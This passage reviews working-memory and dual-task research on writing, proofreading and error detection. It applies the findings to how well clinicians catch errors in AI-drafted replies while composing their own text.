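The theory therefore predicts little interference for the eye surgeons who left three-quarters of their drafts untouched. If they checked the drafts poorly, resource conflict is unlikely to be the reason. Clinicians who write most of each reply themselves would provide a better test, as long as they keep the AI draft in view and continue to check it as they write.

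### Predictions that could fail

Finding that people catch fewer errors while writing would not show that they have multiple resources. Kahneman's single supply of effort predicts the same thing. The predictions that can separate the theories compare writing with another task of equal difficulty:

- People who review an AI text while composing should lose more, across both tasks, than people who review it while doing an equally hard visual-spatial task. Equal losses would count against the theory.
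- Making the writing harder should damage the review more than making the spatial task harder by the same amount. If both changes do the same damage, the code of the second task doesn't matter.
- Telling people to favour the review should improve it more, and cost the other task more, when that task is writing. Navon and Gopher plot this trade-off as a curve, the performance operating characteristic. Two tasks with no resources in common give a square corner, since a person can do her best at both.
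- Hearing the AI text should reduce the combined loss compared with reading it, even when the written version is so close to the person's own text that she hardly has to move her eyes. If the advantage appears only when the texts are far apart, eye movements are the better explanation.

All four assume that the tasks together overload people and that the experimenter scores both of them.

The experimenter also has to code the tasks before collecting data. Suppose people's reviewing accuracy drops as much when they work on the floor plan as when they write. A defender of the theory could then say that typing is a response, rescore the writing pair at 7 and count the equal drop as a success. If the experimenter has already classified composing as verbal thinking, matched the difficulty of the two tasks and confirmed that people are overloaded, the same result would be strong evidence that sharing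 a verbal code adds little to the difficulty of reviewing while writing.

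## What writing and reviewing demand of working memory

Decades of research on writers can help an experimenter decide in advance whether composing is a verbal task. Much of this research tests a model that the psychologist Ronald Kellogg published in 1996. He combined Baddeley's account of working memory with John Hayes and Linda Flower's earlier division of writing into planning ideas, translating them into sentences, and reviewing both the ideas and the text. Kellogg split reviewing into reading and editing, added the movements of handwriting or typing, and proposed which parts of working memory each process uses.

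| Process | Central executive | Phonological loop | Visuo-spatial sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ideas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Translating ideas into sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editing | Yes | No | No |
| Programming hand movements | Yes, but very little in practised adults | No | No |
| Making the movements | No | No | No |

A writer planning directions to a clinic may picture the entrance, which would use the sketchpad. When she translates the idea into words, she may try out a clause in inner speech before typing it, which would use the phonological loop. Editing, in Kellogg's sense, means noticing a mismatch between what she intended and what she produced, whether it is a slip like "hte" or an argument in the wrong order. His claim that editing uses only the central executive is the most disputed part of the model.

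In Kellogg's terms, a doctor who checks an AI draft is reading and editing. If she composes her own reply at the same time, the two tasks compete for the central executive throughout, and for the phonological loop whenever she reads the draft while forming a sentence. Kellogg's account doesn't fit this case perfectly, because it describes editing as comparing a text with one's own intentions, while the doctor compares the draft with what she knows about the operation.

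### Composing already includes reviewing

Writers go back and forth between planning, translating ideas into sentences, and reviewing, often within one paragraph, and may reject a sentence before typing any of it. Kellogg, Whiteford and colleagues (2013), in *Working Memory in Written Composition*, describe a way to observe this. A beep interrupts the writer at random moments. She says "stop" as fast as she can, then presses a button to show whether she was planning, translating or reviewing. The longer she takes to say "stop", the more attention she was giving to the writing.

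A doctor who composes a reply while checking an AI draft therefore has two texts to review. She has to notice that her own sentence about eye drops is ambiguous and that the draft gives the wrong recovery time. Checking the draft competes with both writing and checking her reply. If she prioritizes the draft, the errors may appear in her reply instead.

Knowing the subject makes composing less demanding. In an experiment that Kellogg and colleagues describe, people wrote an account of half an inning of baseball while listening for signals. Those who knew the game well responded to the signals significantly faster than those who knew little about it. An eye surgeon writing about a cataract operation may likewise have more attention left for reviewing AI-written text than a trainee would, although the baseball writers had only their own stories to check.

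### Writing with part of working memory occupied

*The structure of writing processes as revealed by secondary task demands* (2002) reports experiments in which Ransdell, Levy and Kellogg gave students a second task while they wrote essays. They used average sentence length to gauge how well the students were turning ideas into sentences. In one experiment, the students wrote with speech playing in the background. In another, they also had to press a button when they heard a target word. In the last, they had to remember six random digits while they wrote, recall them, and start again with a new set.

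Background speech shortened sentences by about half a word, listening for a target word by just over a word, and remembering six digits by about three words. The half-word effect is doubtful. Kellogg and colleagues called it small but reliable in their 2013 review, but according to the original paper's abstract, only speech that the students had to attend to shortened sentences reliably.

The digits also cut the students' writing speed by nearly half and lowered the quality of their essays. Background speech slowed them down without affecting quality, whether or not they had to attend to it. Ransdell and colleagues concluded that competing tasks first disrupt the timing of writing and damage quality only when the load is heavier. In the terms of multiple resource theory, the students' allocation policy was to protect quality and let speed drop. A doctor with no deadline might likewise take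 longer to protect the quality of her work.

Remembering digits requires both verbal resources and general attention, so these experiments don't distinguish a shortage of one from a shortage of the other. Chenoweth and Hayes designed an experiment to do so, reported in *The inner voice in writing* (2003). People typed sentences describing cartoons while repeating the word "tap" aloud (articulatory suppression), tapping a foot at the same pace, or doing neither. Both kinds of tapping required them to keep up a rhythm, but only the spoken one used words.

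Repeating "tap" aloud slowed writing by about a fifth, while foot tapping had no reliable effect. Writers also made the most grammatical, spelling and typing errors when they repeated the word. In another test, Chenoweth and Hayes made the text invisible to see whether the writers slowed down only because they had trouble rereading their sentences. Again, only repeating "tap" slowed them, so articulatory suppression seems to interfere directly with composing sentences.

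This is some of the best evidence that composing needs a specifically verbal resource. That conclusion assumes foot tapping is as demanding as speaking in every respect except the words, and a foot rhythm may be easier to keep up. Still, foot tapping had no reliable effect, so coordinating two activities probably wasn't the main problem.

Levy and Marek found in 1998 that background speech also led writers to make grammatical mistakes in number and tense, and that scrambled speech did as much harm as speech that made sense. Scrambled speech has no message to confuse with the writer's own, so the sounds of the words must have caused the mistakes. Mixing up the contents of two verbal tasks may therefore explain some of the interference between them, but not all of it. A doctor reading an AI draft is trying to understand it, so she could suffer both from the words themselves and from confusing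 the draft's meaning with her own.

Kellogg (2004), in *Working memory components in written sentence generation*, found no such effect on grammar when students wrote sentences containing two given nouns while remembering a shape, three digits or six digits. Spelling errors didn't increase either, and only the six digits shortened the sentences. Verbal loads don't all impair writing in the same way, possibly because holding digits leaves gaps in which a writer can use inner speech, while repeating a word aloud blocks it almost continuously.

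### How much writing disrupts another task

To find out whether people review less accurately while writing, researchers need to measure how much writing impairs performance on a second task. Olive, Kellogg and Piolat (2008) did this in *Verbal, visual, and spatial working memory demands during text composition*. Students wrote a persuasive text by hand while doing a verbal, visual or spatial task on a screen. The researchers compared their scores on that task with their scores when they did it without writing.

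Writing reduced accuracy by about 8% on both the verbal and visual tasks, but by less than 3% on the spatial task. The three tasks did not differ in how much they disrupted the writing. This makes the accuracy losses easier to compare, because there is no sign that students protected their writing more during one task than another.

In *Verbal, visual, and spatial working memory in written language production* (2007), students wrote definitions of nouns while responding to stimuli that appeared 15 to 45 seconds apart. In the verbal task, they saw a syllable such as "BA" and decided whether it matched the previous one. In the visual task they compared shapes, and in the spatial task they compared positions on the screen. Writing slowed their responses to syllables whether the nouns were concrete or abstract. It interfered with comparing shapes only when the nouns were concrete, and it did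 not interfere with comparing positions.

The small loss on spatial tasks fits multiple resource theory, since a task about position shares no code with writing. The loss on shapes is harder to fit into a theory with only two codes, because a shape is not a word. The 2007 result suggests that this loss occurs because writers picture concrete things while they plan, which uses the same resource as remembering a shape. For example, a doctor explaining where to put an eye shield probably pictures the eye.

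This complicates the comparison between writing and arranging a floor plan. If people have to remember the shapes of furniture, and the AI draft describes things they can picture, arranging the floor plan may interfere with reviewing the draft even though only the reviewing involves words. Using a second task that involves only positions would make the comparison clearer.

Even tasks about position may interfere with writing. Kellogg and colleagues report that Raulerson, Whiteford and Kellogg repeated the sentence-writing experiment in 2010 and found interference with both shapes and positions, although syllables caused far more. Their participants wrote many more sentences by hand, but nobody has explained why this would change the result. Lea and Levy found that a verbal memory task disrupted composition by 21% and a visuo-spatial one by 13%. When Galbraith and colleagues had students organise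 ideas into an outline, tracking a moving target made the outline worse, while flickering visual noise had no effect.

Predictions about which writing process needs which working memory store have also failed. In *The role of working memory in planning and generating written sentences*, Kellogg, Turner and colleagues (2016) had 46 students write sentences containing two related or two unrelated nouns. They expected unrelated nouns to require more visual working memory, since linking them takes more planning. Instead, the related nouns placed a large demand on verbal working memory. The researchers suggest that when an idea is easy to plan, writers may start finding words sooner, so the verbal work begins while the second task is still under way.

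The 8% loss on the syllable task shows that writing impairs another verbal task that people do in the same period, even a very simple one. It doesn't predict how many errors a doctor would miss in an AI draft, because comparing two syllables takes only a moment and requires no medical knowledge.

### Correcting errors while repeating a word

In 2006, Hayes and Chenoweth used a task closer to reviewing to test Kellogg's claim that editing doesn't use the phonological loop. Twenty people retyped texts from one computer window into another and could correct mistakes as they went. They hadn't written the texts, so they didn't have to plan ideas or compose sentences. For part of the experiment, they repeated "tap" aloud.

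People left significantly more errors uncorrected when they repeated a word while copying than when they copied in silence. Kellogg's 1996 model predicts little difference, because it claims that editing makes no demand on the phonological loop, and repeating a word occupies the loop but takes little attention. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the result seriously challenges the model, and they now call that claim "tenuous".

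Hayes and Chenoweth's result matters for AI review because the participants were checking words that someone else had chosen. Articulatory suppression had already slowed people who were composing, but it might have interfered only with their search for words. Hayes and Chenoweth's participants didn't have to search for words, and they still left more mistakes in the text with suppression.

They may have left those mistakes because they noticed fewer of them, or because they made more in the first place. Copying requires a person to read a phrase, remember it while looking at the other window, and type it. Repeating a word would interfere with remembering the phrase. In an invented example, someone makes 20 mistakes while copying in silence and corrects 15. While repeating "tap", she makes 32 and corrects 24. She leaves 8 mistakes instead of 5, even though she is just as good at spotting them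 and corrects three-quarters both times.

Planted errors would avoid this problem, as long as people could not create or remove them by copying badly.

The 2013 review also questions whether articulatory suppression impaired editing or only reading. In the original model, reading already used the phonological loop. If people took in less of what they had typed, they would miss errors even if the process that detects mismatches was working normally. Suppression could also have impaired the typing itself. Kellogg and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with invisible text. People who can't see what they have typed can still catch some mistakes because they notice a wrong word or spelling before they type it. If saying "tap" repeatedly still left more errors uncorrected, impaired reading of the typed text could not be the reason.

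Kellogg needs to know which process suffered to repair his model. That matters less for a doctor checking an AI draft, because she has to read the draft to check it. If verbal load makes her read it less well, she will miss errors whether or not editing also uses the phonological loop.

By contrast, Levy and Marek (1999) found that irrelevant speech had no effect on people copying and correcting text, although the same kind of speech disrupted people who were composing sentences. This fits Kellogg's original claim that editing doesn't use the phonological loop. But the essay experiments showed that background speech is a weak load. People can ignore much of what they hear, while repeating a word forces them to keep producing speech. This difference could explain why Levy and Marek found no effect when the other experiment did. Their result is therefore better evidence that editing tolerates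 a little verbal interference than that it uses no verbal resource.

Even if Hayes and Chenoweth's result holds, copying text differs greatly from overseeing AI. The copyists could check their work word by word against the correct text in the next window. An AI draft comes with no correct version, and its worst errors are often fluent but false sentences. The copyists' second task, repeating "tap", was also far simpler than composing a reply. On Kellogg's model, composing should interfere more because it needs the phonological loop and much more of the central executive, but the experiment did not test this.

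### Which errors depend on working memory

*Working-Memory and Error-Detection in Texts* (Larigauderie et al., 1998) tested error detection more directly. People looked for errors in a text with or without a second task designed to occupy the central executive or the phonological loop. The errors were typographical, orthographic (misspellings), or semantic and syntactic (affecting sense or grammar). The researchers also varied how much text a person had to consider to recognise an error, from one word to several clauses.

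| What the reader has to detect | Needs the central executive? | Needs the phonological loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Typographical errors | No | Only if the reader must look beyond one word |
| Misspellings | Yes | Only if the reader must look beyond one word |
| Errors of meaning or grammar | Yes | Only if the reader must look beyond one word |

The central executive mattered more as the amount of text increased. Suppose a draft tells a patient to avoid swimming for two weeks, then three sentences later says he can swim after five days. Each sentence is correct English, so a doctor reviewing the draft has to remember the first instruction while reading the rest to notice the contradiction. Larigauderie and colleagues attribute the difficulty of semantic errors to this kind of load.

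AI drafts seldom contain typing errors, so most of the errors a reviewer has to catch are errors of meaning. If the 1998 results carry over, people who write while reviewing should mainly miss contradictions and claims that don't fit their context, but still catch misspelt words almost as often as when they only review. A researcher who planted only typing errors could therefore find no interference and wrongly conclude that people can do both tasks well at once. Unlike the errors in a proofreading test, though, a factual error such as a false recovery time may not be detectable from the text alone.

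*Proofreading by students* (Larigauderie and colleagues, 2020) complicates the claim about typographical errors. Undergraduates took working-memory tests and then looked for errors. They found typographical errors most easily, grammatical errors less easily and lexical errors (misspellings of real words) least easily. Students who were better at storing visual and spatial information, and at storing and processing verbal information at the same time, found more typographical and lexical errors. The researchers class the combined storing and processing of verbal information as an executive ability. Its link to finding typographical errors is therefore surprising, since finding them had not required the central executive in the 1998 study.

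In 1998, the researchers reduced people's available capacity, so their results are evidence about cause. The 2020 study compared people who differed in working memory, and those with better working memory may also read more carefully or know more spellings. The 1998 design is therefore more useful for predicting what happens when a reviewer takes on a second task.

Practice can also change how people detect errors. Dedayan, Largy and Negro (2006), in *Mémoire de Travail et détection d'erreurs d'accord verbal*, distinguish two ways of checking whether a French verb agrees with its subject. Novices apply the rule step by step, while experts respond automatically to pairs of endings that do or don't usually occur together. An automatic check should need less working memory, so an experienced editor might still notice bad grammar while writing. She might still miss a false statement, because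 it contains no familiar pair of endings to alert her.

*Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* reports two eye-tracking experiments in which fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) predicted how many errors people found, but working-memory capacity did not. People missed wrong words more often than misspellings, and missed errors in short grammatical words more often than errors in words that carry content. A reader who skips over "not" in advice about which medicines to stop could miss an error that reverses its meaning.

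Those experiments mainly tested whether people proofread their own writing badly, as Daneman and Stainton had reported in 1993. Their students wrote an essay about student life for 30 minutes and proofread an essay 20 minutes later. They missed more errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other students. But they found more errors in another student's essay when they had already read an error-free version. Some familiarity apparently helped, because they knew what the text was supposed to say.

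Daneman and Stainton then repeated the experiment with a two-week gap and concluded that people probably do worse on their own text because they know it extremely well, not because they wrote it. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that writers rereading their own sentences rely on what they expect to find and use less working memory than they would for an unfamiliar text. The first of the later eye-tracking experiments found no effect. In the second, participants studied their own text to make it even more familiar, but the effect was still weak and not statistically significant.

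The doctor should therefore find errors slightly more easily in an AI draft than in her own writing on first reading, because she doesn't yet know what the draft contains. This advantage may disappear once she has reworked the draft several times and knows its sentences nearly as well as her own. Familiarity would make her miss errors even after she has stopped writing, so an experimenter could mistake its effect for dual-task interference. To avoid this, the experimenter could give equally unfamiliar drafts to people with and without a writing task.

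### A verbal resource or a general one

The experiments support two explanations of why a second task harms writing or reviewing. Both tasks may need a verbal resource, as multiple resource theory predicts, or both may need the central executive. The second explanation is close to Kahneman's theory that tasks draw on a single supply of effort.

Kellogg (2001), in *Competition for Working Memory among Writing Processes*, argues that writing processes share a general resource. Students wrote narrative, descriptive or persuasive texts, by hand or on a word processor, and responded to beeps. Kellogg assumed that students had more practice at planning stories than other texts, and at handwriting than typing. That was a safer assumption then than it would be now. If each process had its own resource, making one easier should not leave more capacity for the others.

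When planning was easy, students responded to the beeps faster during planning, translating and reviewing. When the hand movements were easy, responses sped up more during reviewing than during planning. Capacity that one process didn't use had apparently become available to the others, so Kellogg concluded that the processes compete for a common, general-purpose resource.

His method somewhat favours this conclusion, because responding to a beep takes attention but hardly any verbal memory. It can therefore show that general attention is scarce, but not whether inner speech is too. The experiment is good evidence that a general resource exists but weak evidence that it is the only one.

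Vanderberg and Swanson reached a similar conclusion in *Which Components of Working Memory Are Important in the Writing Process?* (2007), which compared 160 high-school students on tests of memory and writing. Students with a stronger central executive did better at planning, writing and revision, and on most measures of grammar, punctuation and similar details. According to the 2013 review, differences in the phonological loop and the sketchpad did not predict performance.

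This doesn't contradict the experiments with articulatory suppression. A student whose phonological loop holds six words and one whose loop holds eight may both have enough for an ordinary sentence, so the difference would not affect their essays, whereas repeating "tap" keeps both students from using the loop. Vanderberg and Swanson also scored finished work, and a writer could have made up for a brief loss of inner speech by taking longer or revising more.

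The strongest evidence for a verbal resource is the comparison between spoken tapping and foot tapping, supported by the finding that syllables interfered more than positions. The strongest evidence for a general resource is the competition Kellogg found between writing processes, together with the central executive's role in detecting errors of meaning. The six-digit task fits either explanation. Kellogg and colleagues list remembering digits as a way to occupy verbal working memory, but elsewhere in the same review they treat the three-word loss it caused as an effect on the central executive.

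Both resources probably matter, but their relative importance varies across parts of the work. If so, replacing writing with an equally hard non-verbal task would restore some of the accuracy a doctor loses when checking text, but much of the loss would remain, especially for errors she can recognise only by comparing several sentences.

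## Doing both at once or taking turns: rival accounts and the evidence from writers

A doctor with an AI draft beside her own reply can put either one aside whenever she likes. The writers in the working-memory experiments couldn't, because they had to keep repeating a word or remembering digits as they wrote. If the doctor takes turns and carries nothing over from one text to the other, multiple resource theory predicts no loss from resource conflict, but some rival theories predict she will still lose time or accuracy.

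### Whether people read and compose at the same moment

People can read while they type or write down words. Copy typists, for example, read ahead of what they are typing. In 1976, the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser had two students read short stories while writing down dictated words. After some weeks of practice, the students read at normal speed, understood the stories, and could even sort the dictated words by meaning. But they didn't have to compose anything or look for mistakes in the stories.

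When people compose, they do much of their reading in pauses. Torrance, Johansson and colleagues, in *Reading During the Composition of Multi-Sentence Texts*, tracked the eyes of competent adults writing short expository texts. The writers spent about 13% of their time looking back at what they had written, and were much more likely to do so just before starting a new sentence. Only 36% of these look-backs involved sustained reading, in which the eyes moved steadily along a line. In the rest, their eyes hopped back and forth between words.

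In the first of the two experiments, 16 students wrote an essay and later read another student's essay to judge its quality. Sustained reading accounted for 72% of their eye fixations when they were judging an essay and 8% when they were writing one. Torrance and colleagues left out fixations that overlapped with typing, so they can't say how much people read as they typed. They suggest that writers look back more to plan what comes next than to find errors. A doctor who glances at an AI draft while writing a sentence may likewise be looking for material rather than checking the draft.

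None of this rules out judging one text while composing another, at least for a few words at a time. But a doctor who has to look at both texts will mostly alternate between them. How well she checks depends on how much each switch disrupts her work and on what she still has in mind from the text she just left.

### One decision at a time

The psychologist Harold Pashler argued for the bottleneck theory, which holds that people can make only one central decision at a time, such as choosing how to respond to something they have just seen. They can perceive something for one task while acting on another, but a second decision can't begin until the first is made.

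For example, suppose a person needs 100 milliseconds to perceive a signal, 150 to choose a response and 100 to make it. She responds to a single signal in 350 milliseconds. If a second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, she perceives it by the 150-millisecond mark but is still choosing her first response until 250. The second decision waits 100 milliseconds, so her second response takes 450. If the signals arrive at least 150 milliseconds apart, the second decision doesn't have to wait. These times are invented, but experimenters have found this kind of delay in many pairs of simple tasks.

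A bottleneck should mainly slow review down. While the doctor is choosing a word for her own sentence, she can't decide whether a claim in the draft is true, but the claim stays on the screen until she gets to it. She should check as accurately as usual and finish later. She would miss more errors only if she ran out of time or her eyes moved past a claim before she had judged it.

In multiple resource theory, two tasks can share a resource, and they should interfere less when their codes differ. In the bottleneck theory, the code makes no difference, so deciding where to put a desk on a floor plan would delay the doctor's judgement of a claim as long as choosing a word would, provided the two decisions took equally long. The bottleneck theory is hard to apply to whole texts because its evidence comes mostly from responses that take about a second or less, and judging a medical claim probably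 takes a series of decisions.

### Whether spatial and verbal tasks escape interference

Some pairs of tasks seem not to delay each other even when both require decisions at the same moment, although they always should if every decision had to pass through the bottleneck. In *Separation of Tasks Into Distinct Domains, Not Set-Level Compatibility, Minimizes Dual-Task Interference*, Halvorson and Hazeltine (2019) compared four groups of 20 students, one of them from an earlier experiment. Each student responded to a picture of a hand by pressing one of two keys, and to a spoken word by saying "cat" or "dog".

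In two groups, the picture showed a finger pressing down, and the student pressed with the same finger. This task was purely spatial. In the other two groups, the hand made the shape of a V or a W, and the student had to remember which key went with which shape. Halvorson and Hazeltine added up the slowing on both tasks when students responded to the picture and the word together. There was no slowing with the spatial pictures (the total was −25 milliseconds), but the total with the V and W was 92 milliseconds.

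Halvorson and Hazeltine suggest that students silently named the letters, which brought words into a task that didn't need them. If so, making one task visual and the other auditory wasn't enough to prevent interference. The V and W task was also harder when students did it alone (634 milliseconds against 476), which could explain some of the difference. However, the researchers point out that in their earlier work, having to press with the opposite finger from the one pictured slowed students on each task alone but added no further delay when they did both.

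Another of their results doesn't fit. They expected interference to increase when students had to answer "cat" or "dog" to the words "red" and "green" instead of repeating them, but it didn't.

Whether the spatial and verbal tasks escaped interference also depends on the baseline. Halvorson and Hazeltine compared double responses with blocks in which either task might come up next, so students already had to be ready for both. Their reported reaction times also show that, compared with blocks containing only one task, students with spatial pictures were about 65 milliseconds slower across the two responses, and those with the V and W were about 210 milliseconds slower. The spatial and verbal tasks therefore still interfered with each other, but much less than the tasks using the V and W did.

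Multiple resource theory can explain the difference between the groups, which a strict bottleneck can't easily do. Everyone in this dispute expects two verbal tasks to interfere with each other, so the dispute doesn't change the prediction for a doctor who reviews while writing. It does affect the prediction for the comparison task, arranging a floor plan. If that task is purely spatial, it should delay her review much less than writing does, but it may not if people silently name the furniture.

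### A single resource shared through time

Evie Vergauwe, Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos tested the separation of verbal and spatial resources more directly in *Do Mental Processes Share a Domain-General Resource?* (2010). People kept verbal or visuospatial information in memory while they processed other verbal or visuospatial material. In all four combinations, they remembered less as the processing became more demanding. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of activity compete for one general resource.

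In the theory behind this experiment, what people hold in mind fades while their attention is elsewhere, and they refresh it whenever their attention is free. The load of a task is therefore the proportion of time for which it takes up attention:

load = N × a / T

N is the number of steps in the task, a is how long each step occupies attention, and T is the total time available. If a doctor checks four claims in 10 seconds and each claim needs 2 seconds of attention, the load is 0.8. If she gives herself 20 seconds, it falls to 0.4.

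If she is holding half a sentence about swimming in mind during those 10 seconds, she has only 2 seconds to refresh it. She will probably either lose some of it or take time from the claims to refresh it and judge them less accurately. Working more slowly should protect both the half-sentence and her accuracy. On this account, remembering a position on a floor plan should be about as hard to combine with the checking as remembering the half-sentence, whereas multiple resource theory would attribute the interference to the words in both tasks.

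The finding seems to contradict Eggemeier and Stadler's. Their students did a spatial memory task and a verbal one together, and making either task harder did not worsen performance on the other. Under the formula, the harder verbal task may have added too little load for their experiment to detect. Comparing a letter with four memorised letters instead of two usually takes less than a tenth of a second longer, and the letters came once a second, so the load would have risen by less than 0.1.

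A general resource probably doesn't fully explain interference in writers, because repeating a word slowed them and tapping a foot did not. Still, memory got worse in all four combinations, which is strong evidence that keeping the codes separate doesn't remove interference.

### Threaded cognition

*Threaded Cognition* (Salvucci and Taatgen, 2008) compares a person doing several tasks to a cook filling several orders. The fish can bake while the pasta boils, but the cake has to wait if it needs the oven at a different temperature, and sometimes everything waits for the cook. Each task is a "thread" of steps that use vision, hearing, the hands or memory. Threads can use different resources at once, but only one thread can use each resource at a time. In Wickens's model, by contrast, two tasks can share a resource as long as their combined demand stays below its capacity.

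Threaded cognition also differs from a single-bottleneck account because a task can be held up in several places, including memory retrieval. While a doctor is trying to recall the usual recovery time after a cataract operation, she can't retrieve the right medical term for her own sentence. According to Salvucci and Taatgen, unfamiliar tasks depend on memory for nearly every step, so beginners find it especially hard to combine two of them.

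The bottleneck most relevant to taking turns is the problem state, which Taatgen and his colleagues added to the theory later. It holds the intermediate result of a task, such as 3x = 12 when someone is solving 3x − 10 = 2 in her head. It can hold only one task's result at a time, so a person who switches between two tasks that both need it has to replace its contents at each switch.

Borst, Taatgen and colleagues (2010), in *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, tested this by scanning students' brains as they alternated between two tasks, entering one digit of a subtraction, then one letter of a string, then the next digit. In the hard subtraction, they had to remember whether they had borrowed from the next column. In the hard letter task, they saw a ten-letter word once and had to remember both the word and how far they had got. The easy versions gave them nothing to remember between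 turns.

Accuracy on both tasks fell furthest when both were hard, by more than the sum of the drops from each difficulty alone. The students never did the two tasks at the same time, so they must have lost accuracy because they had to remember information from one task while working on the other. In the researchers' computer model, changing or restoring the problem state takes about 200 milliseconds, and the model sometimes retrieves an outdated one. The study had only ten usable participants, but Borst and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier experiments.

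Taatgen, in *When does doing two things at once work?*, puts the time needed to restore a task's contents at a few hundred milliseconds. A doctor who switched a dozen times while handling one reply would lose only about two to five seconds. Restoring the wrong contents would do more harm. She might come back to the draft believing she had already checked the paragraph about eye drops, or compare a claim with the recovery time for another operation.

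Threaded cognition therefore predicts some missed errors even when the doctor takes turns, but only when both tasks require her to remember something. Borst and colleagues note that people don't need to hold a result in mind if they can see it, for example on paper. A half-typed sentence on the screen, or a mark showing how far she has checked, should prevent many of these misses. Wickens's formula predicts more interference instead, because it adds a point when both tasks use the eyes.

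### Mixing up the two texts

The doctor might also confuse the contents of the two texts. The AI's draft tells the patient to wait one week before swimming, but she means to write two in her own reply. With both numbers in mind, she may type "one week" by mistake. Or, having just settled on two weeks, she may glance at the draft, think it also says two, and miss the error.

Halvorson and Hazeltine call this kind of interference crosstalk. The evidence for it comes from much simpler tasks than writing, so extending it to whole sentences is speculative. But crosstalk predicts that the doctor should mainly miss the errors that her own sentence has just corrected, whereas a shortage of mental resources should make her miss errors of many kinds.

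Confusion could slow her down slightly while she works out which text a phrase came from, but it would mainly affect her accuracy. Taking turns wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because she still remembers the first text when she turns to the second.

The accounts therefore make different predictions about how well the doctor reviews:

| Account | Composing at the same time | Taking turns, with enough time | Arranging a floor plan instead of writing |
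|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple resource theory | Less accurate, if she favours the writing | No loss if she carries nothing over | Less interference |
| Bottleneck | Slower, and less accurate only if time runs out | No loss | Same delay, if the decisions take as long |
| Single general resource | Less accurate as the tasks take up more of her time | Little loss if she has nothing to remember | Same loss, if it takes as much attention |
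| Threaded cognition | Slower whenever both tasks need the same resource | Slower after switches, with some errors, if both tasks leave something to remember | Same switching cost, if the plan also leaves something to remember |
| Content confusion | Misses errors that her own text corrects | Much the same | Few mix-ups |

### Finishing a sentence before correcting an error

Leijten, De Maeyer and Van Waes (2011), in *Coordinating sentence composition with error correction*, came closer to the doctor's situation by giving people a text to correct and a sentence to write. Sixty Dutch-speaking students, aged 18 to 22, completed 60 short sentences each. They first read a sentence such as "Because it has rained, the street is wet", then saw "The street is wet, because" and had to finish it. In 24 of the 60, the part they were given contained an error, which they had to correct either before or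 after finishing the sentence.

The errors were typical of typing or of speech-recognition software. Some were non-words, such as "streert" for "street", and others were real words that didn't fit, such as "drained" for "rained". Each student did half the sentences after hearing the given part read aloud and half without hearing it. The students also pressed a button as fast as they could whenever they heard a beep, so that the researchers could measure how much attention the sentence was taking up.

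Students who tended to finish the sentence first corrected 87% of the errors, compared with 81% for those who tended to correct first, a statistically significant difference. This fits the idea that people check better once they have written down what they had in mind. Some students gave a similar reason for postponing corrections, saying they were afraid of losing the gist of what they were about to write.

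The students chose their own order, however, so other explanations are just as good. Careful students may have preferred to finish the sentence first. Students who finished first also had another chance to see the error when they went back to it. The two groups were also less different than their labels imply. Leijten and colleagues split the students at the median, and those in the "immediate" group still finished the sentence first in 46% to 88% of cases, so the comparison is between students who almost always postponed corrections and students who postponed them less often.

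Comparing students' work with and without hearing the text beforehand gives better evidence about order, because every student did both. When a sentence contained an error, students finished the sentence before correcting the error 94% of the time if they had heard the text, and 66% if they had only seen it. They also started sooner when they had heard it, after 1.5 seconds instead of 2.8. But they corrected the same proportion of errors in both conditions, about 80%.

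Hearing a recording of the text led students to finish the sentence before correcting the error, but it didn't raise their accuracy score. This is some evidence that keeping an unfinished sentence in mind doesn't make people much less accurate at correcting errors, though the recording may have had other effects that cancelled out a gain. Leijten and colleagues suggest that students who had heard the text concentrated on producing the rest of the sentence and treated the printed words as little more than a prompt. These students might then have looked at the printed words less carefully.

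Students responded to the beeps more slowly when the text contained a large speech-recognition error than when it contained a small one (443 milliseconds against 366), which suggests that large errors took up more attention. Hearing the text first made no significant difference to their response times overall. Their scores, converted from the statistical model, were about 75% for errors that made a real word and 88% for errors that made a non-word. This difference was in the expected direction but wasn't significant.

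The experiment can't show that writing reduced accuracy, because nobody corrected the sentences without also having to complete them. Leijten and colleagues also scored only the sentences that contained errors, so the 87% group may have been better at detecting errors or more willing to make changes.

People may see an error and leave it for later. In *Reading during sentence composing and error correction* (2010), an eye-tracking experiment with a similar task, people finished the sentence first about 90% of the time. In most of those cases, they had already looked at the error. The researchers take this as a sign that people had at least partly detected the error and postponed correcting it. People can look at a word without noticing that it is wrong, but if the researchers are right, postponing is harmless as long as the person goes back. That is easy with one sentence on the screen, but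 in a long AI draft the doctor might forget which sentence had bothered her.

### Correcting with words in mind

*Coordinating the cognitive processes of writing* (2012) reports two experiments that varied how much people had to remember. Students heard the start of a sentence and memorised one or three words to use in the rest of it. They then saw the start in writing, which contained a wrong word about half the time. When they could choose the order, they finished the sentence first on 88% of trials. They corrected the error first more often when they had only one word to remember.

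In the second experiment, 20 other students had to correct the error first, so they had to remember their words while they looked for it, like the doctor who checks a draft with half a sentence in mind. The students with three words used them all in a grammatical sentence 82% of the time, compared with 92% in the first experiment. With one word, the figures were 97% and 99%. But remembering three words instead of one did not significantly reduce the number of errors they corrected.

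The extra load seems to have harmed the writing but not the correction. This is the expected pattern if the students' allocation policy put the correction first, in line with their instructions. With only 20 students, a small loss in correction could have gone unnoticed, and finding one wrong word in a short sentence is much easier than checking medical advice. But the result is a reason not to assume that review is always the task that suffers.

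### What interruptions do to writing

Switching may disrupt writing more when the text is longer, because the writer has to recover an argument as well as a few words. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2014) had 54 students outline and write three essays. They interrupted each student during the outlining of one essay, during the writing of another, and not at all during the third.

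According to Memory Key's summary of the study, *Interruptions impact the quality of creative work*, the students were interrupted every three minutes to do one minute of arithmetic or a word puzzle, which didn't count towards their 12 minutes for the task. They wrote 315 words without interruptions and 282 when the interruptions came during writing. Interruptions during outlining had no significant effect on length (307 words). Independent graders using a six-point scale gave lower marks to the essays in both interrupted conditions. A second experiment, with 20 minutes for the task and interruptions at random times, had similar results.

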